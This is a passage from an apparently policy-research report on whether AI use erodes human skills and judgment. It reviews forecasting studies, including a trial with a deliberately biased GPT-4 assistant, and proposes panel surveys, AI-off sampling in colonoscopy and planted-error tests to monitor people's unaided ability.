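It is harder to remove people who use AI without mentioning it from the data than to remove declared bots. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, so anyone competing for a prize has a good reason to consult one. Many forecasters use AI openly, so this needn't be cheating. Good Judgment, for example, uses it for tasks from drafting questions to writing reports. A steady human record from 2024 to 2026 could therefore reflect better tools making up for weaker judgment, as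 a steady detection rate could in colonoscopy.

### Harder questions and a faster world

Forecasts about AI itself show how easily a difficult period can look like bad judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists its members as AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, checked its forecasts and several others against events:

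| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
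| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | The median AI researcher expected about 2054 | September 2026 |

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that nearly every group predicted slower AI progress than occurred, and that superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. Someone who saw only these errors might conclude that experts had lost their judgment.

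A better explanation is that AI progress accelerated after 2024. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, and his forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters who made that one reasonable mistake would be wrong on all four questions, so the four misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

Shorter-term forecasts were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, against an actual score of 40.7%. The main failure was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where forecasters expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The questions about 2026 were harder, which is a more likely explanation for the less accurate forecasts than a decline in the experts' judgment.

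The remedy is to compare people who answered the same question on the same date. If heavy and light users of AI both underestimated progress by 50 points, the progress was hard for everyone to predict. If heavy users underestimated it by much more than light users did, their use of AI might be part of the reason.

### Trials of forecasters with AI help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the main trial. In November 2023 the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as a share index and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-4 with instructions to follow good forecasting practice. Others had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a weaker model that wouldn't give forecasts.

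Both GPT-4 assistants reduced people's errors, by 24% and 28%. Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped slightly more, even though its own forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times the true number. One confusing question about Bitcoin drives much of this result, and leaving it out changes the picture:

| Assistant, without the Bitcoin question | Average individual error | Crowd error, based on medians |
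|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Good forecasting practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately biased | 0.47 | 0.28 |

People with the biased assistant did better individually than the control group, but their crowd error was nearly twice as large. The assistant may have saved some people from wild guesses while pulling many in the same wrong direction. Combining forecasts partly cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and with all six questions included, the biased assistant produced the best crowd result. They conclude that the data show no consistent harm to crowd accuracy.

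A smaller pilot suggests that an average can hide very different ways of using AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied 77 people who forecast real events in teams of three, some with AI and some without. Ming sorted the AI users afterwards by how they had worked. Brier scores here are multiplied by 100:

| Group | People | Brier score × 100 |
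|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | — | 5.5 |

The people who used AI to confirm a guess scored worse than the 25 they would have got by saying 50% every time (lower is better). But AI users as a whole averaged about 13.6, close to the 14.7 of people without AI. The groups of nine are very small, and the people who reasoned well with AI also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility, so the way they used it may not have caused their success.

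Neither trial included a later round of forecasts without the AI. Their results show how well people forecast with AI, and perhaps how they use it, but provide no evidence about deskilling or never-skilling.

People may also be adding less to joint forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on predicting the success of new ventures, in which combining the best person's predictions with the best AI's did no better than using the AI's alone. The people and the AI made their predictions separately, so discussion between them might have added something. But where people add almost nothing, their judgment could decline a long way without affecting the accuracy of the joint forecast.

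### Similar forecasts as an early sign

If many people consult the same few AI systems, their forecasts should move closer together. Analysts could see this on the day people make the forecasts, but they could detect a change in accuracy only once the outcomes of enough forecasts are known. Accuracy may even rise at first because the AI gives good advice.

Suppose forecasters' probabilities for an event have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Half of the forecasters then consult an AI system whose answer matches the group's average, and each moves halfway towards it. The standard deviation falls by a fifth, to about 12 points, while the average forecast stays the same. With 35 forecasters, about the size of the economic panel, a year of quarterly surveys before the change and a year after would be just enough to detect that drop, if each survey gave an independent reading. Detecting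 a 20% increase in the same panel's errors would take 59 years of surveys before and 59 years after.

Similarity also matters in itself, because the strength of a crowd comes from mistakes that cancel out. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, their average is worth this many independent forecasters:

**N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

Thirty people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 4.4 independent forecasters. If the correlation rises to 0.5, they are worth only 1.9.

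AI systems could easily cause such a rise, because forecasters who consult different systems may still get similar views. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. By the formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that many leading models make very similar forecasts, although some, such as Grok 4, differ more.

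However, the correlation of errors overstates how much forecasters influence one another. Two people who know nothing and always say 50% make identical errors on every question, even if they have never met or used AI. The spread of the forecasts is a better measure.

Spiro also looked for signs that AI had changed human forecasts on Metaculus by comparing the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023 on 179 questions. The spread of the crowd's forecasts across questions hadn't changed. After allowing for the crowd's movement towards the truth, Spiro found no measurable movement towards the AI's answers. But ChatGPT had been public for only about two months by 1 February, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so it provides almost no evidence about forecasters in 2026.

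Forecasts can converge for many reasons besides AI:

- **Clearer evidence.** Forecasters agree more as an election result becomes obvious.
- **A calmer economy.** The economists Gregory Mankiw, Ricardo Reis and Justin Wolfers found that people disagree more about inflation when it is high or changing quickly.
- **Other people's forecasts.** Metaculus professionals can see and discuss one another's predictions.
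- **Market prices.** Good Judgment notes that forecasts by the AI model GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and people can copy those prices too.
- **A different panel.** The spread shrinks if the most unconventional forecasters leave.

Researchers could narrow down why forecasts become more alike by saving the answers of popular AI systems on the day each question opens. If AI is responsible, forecasts should move towards those answers, including the ones that later prove wrong, and the forecasts of heavy AI users should move most. Clearer evidence about the questions would also bring light users' forecasts closer together, and would move forecasts towards the truth.

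Even a convincing match would show only that forecasters rely on AI. To find out whether they have lost skill, researchers would have to test the same forecasters without AI. They could also plant errors in the AI's advice to see whether forecasters still notice them.

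## What monitoring is missing and how it could be built

No published national series appears to test the same working adults repeatedly without AI and also record how much they use it. A German panel comes closest, but it tests people six to eight years apart. New American surveys will record AI use in detail but won't test skill. A yearly panel that started with about 2,100 adults could detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between heavy and light users. Some clinics could start monitoring sooner because they already collect most of the data.

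### Surveys that come close

Germany's National Educational Panel Study (NEPS) interviews the same adults about once a year and occasionally tests them. It lists supervised reading and mathematics tests for its adult group in 2010–11, 2016–17 and 2024–25. The last two rounds fall on either side of ChatGPT's release, so comparing them can show how each person's scores changed over a period that includes about two years of public chatbots. NEPS also plans to ask how often people use AI to write, translate, plan and program, according to *National Educational Panel Study calls for modules* (2025) by LIfBi, the institute that runs the study.

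That is nearly the missing series, but it produces test results slowly. The 2023–24 round included no tests (Fuß, 2025, *New Scientific Use File of Starting Cohort 6 (Adults) released*). The latest tests ended in May 2025, and 15 months later the institute was still converting the answers into scores (Fuß, 2026, *New Scientific Use File of Starting Cohort 6 (Adults) available*). The adults tested were 38 or older, so the results will not cover beginners. A younger group took tests at 29, but some took them online without supervision and could have asked a chatbot.

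Germany has also retested participants in the OECD's adult survey. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) uses the results to follow 3,263 adults over about three and a half years. Average literacy rose until about age 46 and numeracy until 41. After that, skills declined only among people who used them less than average. This fits the idea that practice preserves skill, but people who read a lot at work differ from others in many ways, and the paper doesn't claim to show cause. Canada, Italy and Poland also followed up with their participants but didn't repeat the tests.

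In the United States, a new panel of about 17,000 young people and their parents is due to begin in autumn 2027, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Privacy Impact Assessment for BLS NLSY27 System*. Earlier panels in this series tested young people's cognitive skills, and researchers have used the scores in more than 500 publications. The bureau's *Supporting Statement for National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 2027 Pretest* names only one assessment for the new panel, a questionnaire on executive function (the mental processes people use to plan and pursue goals). It asks people to rate behaviour and doesn't test whether they can read a contract or work out a percentage.

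Another American survey will add questions about AI in January 2027 and keep them for two years, if the White House budget office approves. It asks people to account for a full day, so it will show which activities they use AI for. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reports that no earlier federal survey has linked AI use to a record of a person's day. A Bureau of Labor Statistics notice (2026) invited public comment on the plan until 8 September.

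Two British surveys also record AI use, but neither tests users' skill or judgment. *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, reports that 20% of workers used software incorporating AI in 2024. A 2025–26 survey by the UK's science and technology department, DSIT, found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months.

### What others have proposed

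Most proposals for better data on AI concern jobs and income. Nine US senators asked the government this spring to improve three labour surveys. In response, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) contains draft questions for the new youth panel and for the monthly survey of 60,000 households behind the unemployment rate. The questions cover how often people use AI, whether their employer provides it and whether it has changed their tasks, but none of them tests a skill. EIG (2026), a US policy organisation, lists efforts that include a letter from economists about AI's effects on the labour market and a proposal to measure AI's contribution to national income.

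*Skill Rot and Skill Augmentation* (Liu, 2026), written for the testing organisation ETS, calls for "valid and timely measurement" of human abilities but proposes no particular statistical series.

Gan and Gan make the most detailed proposal. They want organisations to test whether staff can find errors without the automated checker, repeat the tests over time and set a minimum standard in advance. They model this on nuclear power. American reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test every year.

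Asking people about their own abilities would be much cheaper than testing them, but a drop in confidence doesn't necessarily mean a loss of skill. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of participants confident of solving difficult problems by themselves fell from 90.0% to 72.7% over three waves. They may have lost skill, or they may have become more realistic about skill they never had. Performance with AI would also be a poor guide to what people can do alone. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who used AI scored lower when they later worked alone, while the scores of people who hadn't used it rose.

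No agency has proposed combining a yearly unassisted test with records of AI use. The design below is one way to do it with existing methods.

### Why the same people should take the test again

Adults usually differ far more from each other than from themselves a year later. These differences make a small change hard to detect in a survey that questions new people each year. A panel removes most of them by comparing each person's score with their own earlier one.

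To compare the change among heavy AI users with the change among light users, the number of people needed in each group is:

**People per group = 4 × (1 − r) × 2.8² ÷ d²**

Here *d* is the difference to detect, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between people's scores in successive years. With fresh samples, *r* is zero. For a difference of 0.1:

| Correlation between yearly scores | People needed in each group | People to recruit if 39% drop out |
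|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 310 | 520 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 1,030 |
| 0.6 | 1,250 | 2,070 |
| Fresh samples | 3,100 every year | — |

Assuming simple random sampling and a correlation of 0.8, a two-year comparison needs about 1,250 people with the panel or about 12,500 with fresh samples.

The dropout rate comes from the German retest, in which 60.7% of the original 5,379 participants took part again. Recruiting more people makes up for the smaller numbers but not for bias. For example, if heavy users lose an average of 0.1 standard deviations, and the tenth who lost the most (0.8 each) refuse to take another test without AI, the rest will show an average loss of only 0.02. The German participants who returned had scored slightly higher than those who didn't, and weighting removed that difference. But weighting can't correct for skill lost after the first test, so the panel should pay people well to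 return, and should ask those who refuse at least a few questions.

Measurement error from a short or noisy test lowers the correlation. The OECD's adult survey, PIAAC, gives each person only some of the questions, and *Meet the PIAAC Data* (2025), from the German institute GESIS, warns that the results are "not exact measures of individual performance". A panel would need a longer test of fewer skills.

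Measurement error also causes trouble when groups start at different levels. To correct for regression to the mean, Hanushek and colleagues adjusted everyone's change for their starting score. This removed an apparent loss of numeracy after 40 among the people who used mathematics most. The adjustment makes sense for individuals but is harder to defend for groups. If researchers choose a group for its habits and not its scores, random errors should cancel out within it, so there is no reason to expect its average to drift towards everyone else's.

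Analysts of a panel of AI users would face the same choice. If heavy users start half a standard deviation above light users and the correlation is 0.8, the adjustment alone changes the comparison by 0.1 standard deviations, as much as the effect the panel is meant to detect. Analysts should choose their method before they see the results, and publish the comparison both with and without the adjustment. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using one half to correct for error in the other, which helps when estimating how much skill persists from year to year.

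People also get better at tests they have taken before. The German researchers thought this unlikely to matter in their data, because more than three years had passed between tests, most people got different questions, and nobody learned their score. A yearly test would need a large bank of secret questions and a few hundred new participants each year. Comparing new and returning participants' scores would show how much the returning ones had gained from familiarity.

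### Recording how much people use AI

Questionnaires can cover everyone, but many people don't know how often they use AI, especially when it is built into their email or word processor. If a fifth of the people recorded as heavy users are really light users and vice versa, the measured difference between the groups shrinks by 40%, and the panel needs 1,740 people in each group instead of 630 to detect it.

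Usage logs from employers or AI companies would be more accurate. The panel would need only weekly counts by type of task, not the text anyone typed, and a record of whether the person asked for a finished answer or an explanation. The trials suggest that this difference matters more than total use. Exposure scores for occupations could fill gaps, but colleagues who do the same job differently would get the same score.

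Logs miss AI use on personal phones, and people who agree to share them may not be typical. A sensible compromise is to ask everyone the same questions and collect logs from a consenting minority to check how reliable the answers are. Germany already links survey records to outside data in IAB's *National Educational Panel Study (NEPS), Starting Cohort 6 (SC6) survey data*, which joins the adult panel's test results to official employment records.

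Registries and incident reports need a simpler record for each case. A field with four options would be more useful than the yes-or-no field suggested for colonoscopy: AI unavailable, available but off, on from the start, or consulted only after the person reached a view. The last option matters because the person's first view measures what they can do without help. The software should also record its version number, so that analysts can distinguish changes in doctors from the effects of a software update.

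### Switching the AI off at random

A computer should choose which cases people handle without AI, as a computer chose which days the Polish clinics used AI. If a registry with 34,000 colonoscopies a year switched AI off for a random tenth of them, it would have 3,400 unassisted procedures a year. That would be enough to detect a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 25% between one year and the next, if doctors' own rates didn't drift for other reasons.

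Patients bear the risk of an AI-off sample. In the pooled trials, doctors found adenomas in 8 more patients per 100 with AI than without it, so switching it off for 3,400 patients would leave about 270 with an adenoma that AI would have helped to find. It is still unproven that finding these mostly tiny growths prevents cancer, so a hospital can reasonably defend a small AI-off sample today. It could no longer do so on those grounds if a trial showed fewer cancers with AI.

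Clinics can often measure doctors' unaided skill without withholding AI from patients. A radiologist can record an opinion on a scan before seeing the software's result, then revise it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor could inspect a section of bowel without AI and then again with it, which takes longer but gives the patient the benefit of both. Doctors may concentrate less on the first look if they know a second is coming, so they probably perform slightly worse on it than they would with no AI at all. Comparisons over time still work if that tendency stays constant, which a small number of hospitals could check by turning AI off in randomly chosen cases.

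Skills are easier to monitor in office work. Nobody is harmed if an accountant prepares one set of accounts in 50 without AI, provided someone checks it before it goes to the client.

### Planting errors

Tests taken without AI don't show whether people notice when the AI is wrong. To measure that, testers can put known errors into AI-generated work and count how many of the errors people find. They should also include plenty of correct work so they can count false alarms.

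Gan and Gan recommend scoring such tests with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure from psychology. It converts the share of errors caught and the share of sound work wrongly flagged (false alarms) into positions on a bell curve, then subtracts the second from the first. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors with 5% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.64, as does one who catches 79% with 20% false alarms. The two reviewers are equally able to tell good work from bad, but the second flags work more readily.

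By one calculation, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′, the ability to tell the two apart, with a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches 50% of errors. Comparing two such tests would reliably detect only a fall of about 1.0 or more, equivalent to dropping from 50% of errors caught to 16% with the same rate of false alarms. One person's results are therefore nearly useless for tracking decline. Averaged over 40 reviewers, the same tests could detect a fall from 50% to about 44%, but this estimate doesn't account for reviewers who improve or decline for unrelated reasons.

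Testing the AI alone on the same cases would also help. If it finds most of the errors but people using it find few, those people are ignoring good advice. If its score falls on new cases, the work may have changed in ways it can't handle, and people will need their own skill sooner than expected.

Planted errors test only whether people catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. In medicine, they belong in archived cases and simulations, never in a live patient's record. A company that plants errors in real documents must be sure to remove them all.

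### Telling rustiness from lasting loss

A second test after brief practice would show whether a skill comes back. The whole panel, or a random sample of it, could take the test, practise for an hour with feedback, and then take another version. Light users would need to do this too, because practice improves almost everyone's score.

| Gap between heavy and light users | Before practice | After practice | Likely meaning |
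|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.3 SD | 0.05 SD | Heavy users were mostly rusty |
| Case 2 | 0.3 SD | 0.3 SD | They have lost more than an hour can restore, or never had the skill |

The figures are invented. Earlier scores would show which of the two explanations is right in the second case, since a person who once did well must have had the skill. Another test some weeks later would show whether the recovery lasted.

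Liu and colleagues observed reduced effort, which could look like either case. To test for it, the panel could pay a random half of participants for each correct answer. If payment closes the gap, heavy users can still do the work but are less willing to.

### When workplaces adopt AI at different times

A panel shows whether heavy users decline more than light users, but people choose how much to use AI, so the difference may have other causes. Comparing workplaces that introduce AI at different times works better, because new tests, recessions and pandemics affect early and late adopters alike. Gan and Gan propose randomizing the order in which workplaces get the tool, testing staff before it arrives and repeating the tests as it spreads. They also suggest giving extra training to randomly chosen teams to see whether it prevents a decline.

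In the invented example below, everyone's scores would fall by 1 point a year even without AI, and each year of AI use lowers them by another 2 points.

| | Change in 2027 | Change in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Offices with AI from January 2027 | −3 | −3 |
| Offices with AI from January 2028 | −1 | −3 |

The 2027 comparison correctly shows a loss of 2 points. The 2028 comparison shows zero because the early offices are still declining when the late ones begin. An analyst who used the early offices as the comparison group would wrongly conclude that AI did not harm the late ones. Only offices that don't yet have AI can serve as the comparison group, so a clean comparison is no longer possible once the last office adopts it. If skills take two years to fade and the rollout finishes in one, the comparison will miss most of the loss.

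The method also fails if managers choose the rollout order, because they might start with the strongest team or one that is already struggling. It fails if staff in the "late" offices have already been using chatbots on their phones, which is now likely in most office work. If redundancies or new procedures arrive with the software, their effects would be hard to separate from those of the software. AI outages can't replace a planned rollout, because whatever caused the outage may also have made the work harder.

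Colleagues also resemble one another, so the number of workplaces matters as well as the number of people. If 2% of the variation in how people's scores change lies between workplaces, and each workplace contributes 50 people, the panel needs about 1,240 people per group, from about 25 workplaces, instead of 630.

Hospitals, courts and other places that tightly control their software are the best remaining candidates for this monitoring. The US veterans' health system, for example, is buying AI for all its colonoscopy units. If some units are still waiting for delivery, it could randomise the order in which they receive the AI and record each doctor's unassisted detection rate first.

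### Privacy, cost and skills that may not matter

Workers have good reason to fear a system that records how they use AI and then tests them without it, because an employer could use the results to decide whom to dismiss. People who expect that will refuse to take part, or prepare for the test in ways that make the results unrepresentative. A statistical agency should therefore run the panel and give employers no results, or at most averages for large groups. The law that requires the Bureau of Labor Statistics to keep its survey answers confidential is a model for this. Hospitals are different because they must act if a doctor becomes dangerous, so they should tell doctors in advance which results could affect their right to practise.

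The panel is cheap by the standards of official statistics. At an assumed cost of $500 per supervised session, testing 2,060 people in the first year would cost about $1 million. That would pay for only one comparison of general skills across the workforce. Testing ten professions separately would cost about ten times as much, plus the cost of writing the questions. It makes sense to begin with professions in which people have to take over when the software fails.

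Any test that matters to people changes what they practise. This is partly welcome here, since someone who prepares for an unassisted test is using the skill, but they may practise only what the test covers. Changing the tasks each year helps, and so does making sure the panel's results have no consequences for the people tested.

The hardest objection is that some of these skills may no longer be worth having. *The AI Skill Trap* replies that AI needs a steady supply of high-quality data from people to keep improving. That argument is weak where computers can check answers, and it doesn't show that any particular accountant needs to keep a skill. A better test of whether a skill is worth keeping is what someone would have to do if the AI were unavailable or wrong. Liu points out that AI may make routine drafting less important while organising ideas and judging information remain valuable.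 If so, the panel should measure those two skills and stop tracking routine drafting. Organisations that decide to abandon a skill should record the decision, so that nobody later mistakes the expected decline for a warning.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a warning

Without agreed thresholds, people's opinions of AI will determine whether they call a decline small or alarming. A reasonable rule for the panel would be to investigate if heavy users decline by at least 0.1 standard deviations more than light users and chance is an unlikely explanation. Analysts should report "no important loss" only if the 95% interval rules out a difference that large.

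A panel that covers many groups will produce false alarms. With 20 professions and the usual 5% standard, one will show a statistically significant but false decline about every two years. Requiring a second, independent sample to confirm the result would make this very rare, but it would also miss more real losses. If each sample has an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

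For safety-critical work, a relative decline matters less than whether people can still do the job. Gan and Gan recommend an absolute minimum, such as catching at least half of a specified kind of error without the checker. Retraining takes time, so the alarm has to be set well above that minimum. In their example, people lose 10% of their ability each period and new training starts to help after four periods. To stay above the minimum until then, they must start 37% above it on their model's ability scale.

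### What could start soonest

| Addition | Where it could go | Earliest realistic start |
|---|---|---|
| A field for AI use | Colonoscopy registries | Within months, through a software update |
| Random AI-off cases | Hospitals that already use AI | 2027, after ethical review |
| Scores with automation off | Airlines' existing simulator checks | The next round of checks |
| Questions on AI use | Germany's adult panel | The next yearly interview, if not already included |
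| A short reading and mathematics test | The new American youth panel | Autumn 2027, or the second round |
| A retest of adults first tested in 2022–23 | The OECD's adult survey | 2027 or 2028 |

The start dates are estimates. The step in the first row should come first, because it costs little and all later analysis depends on it. The European endoscopy society's advice on monitoring gives hospitals a reason to add the field now.

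The retest in the last row would do the most to fill the national gap. It would turn the OECD's 2022–23 scores into a baseline for individuals as well as countries. Germany tested 4,793 adults in that round. If it kept their contact details and permission to contact them again, and the same share took part as in its earlier retest, it would have about 2,900 people with scores from before and after AI use spread. Suppose a fifth of them now use AI heavily and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7. The retest could then detect a difference as small as about 0.1 standard deviations between heavy users and everyone else. The longer the retest is delayed, the fewer of these people can be found.
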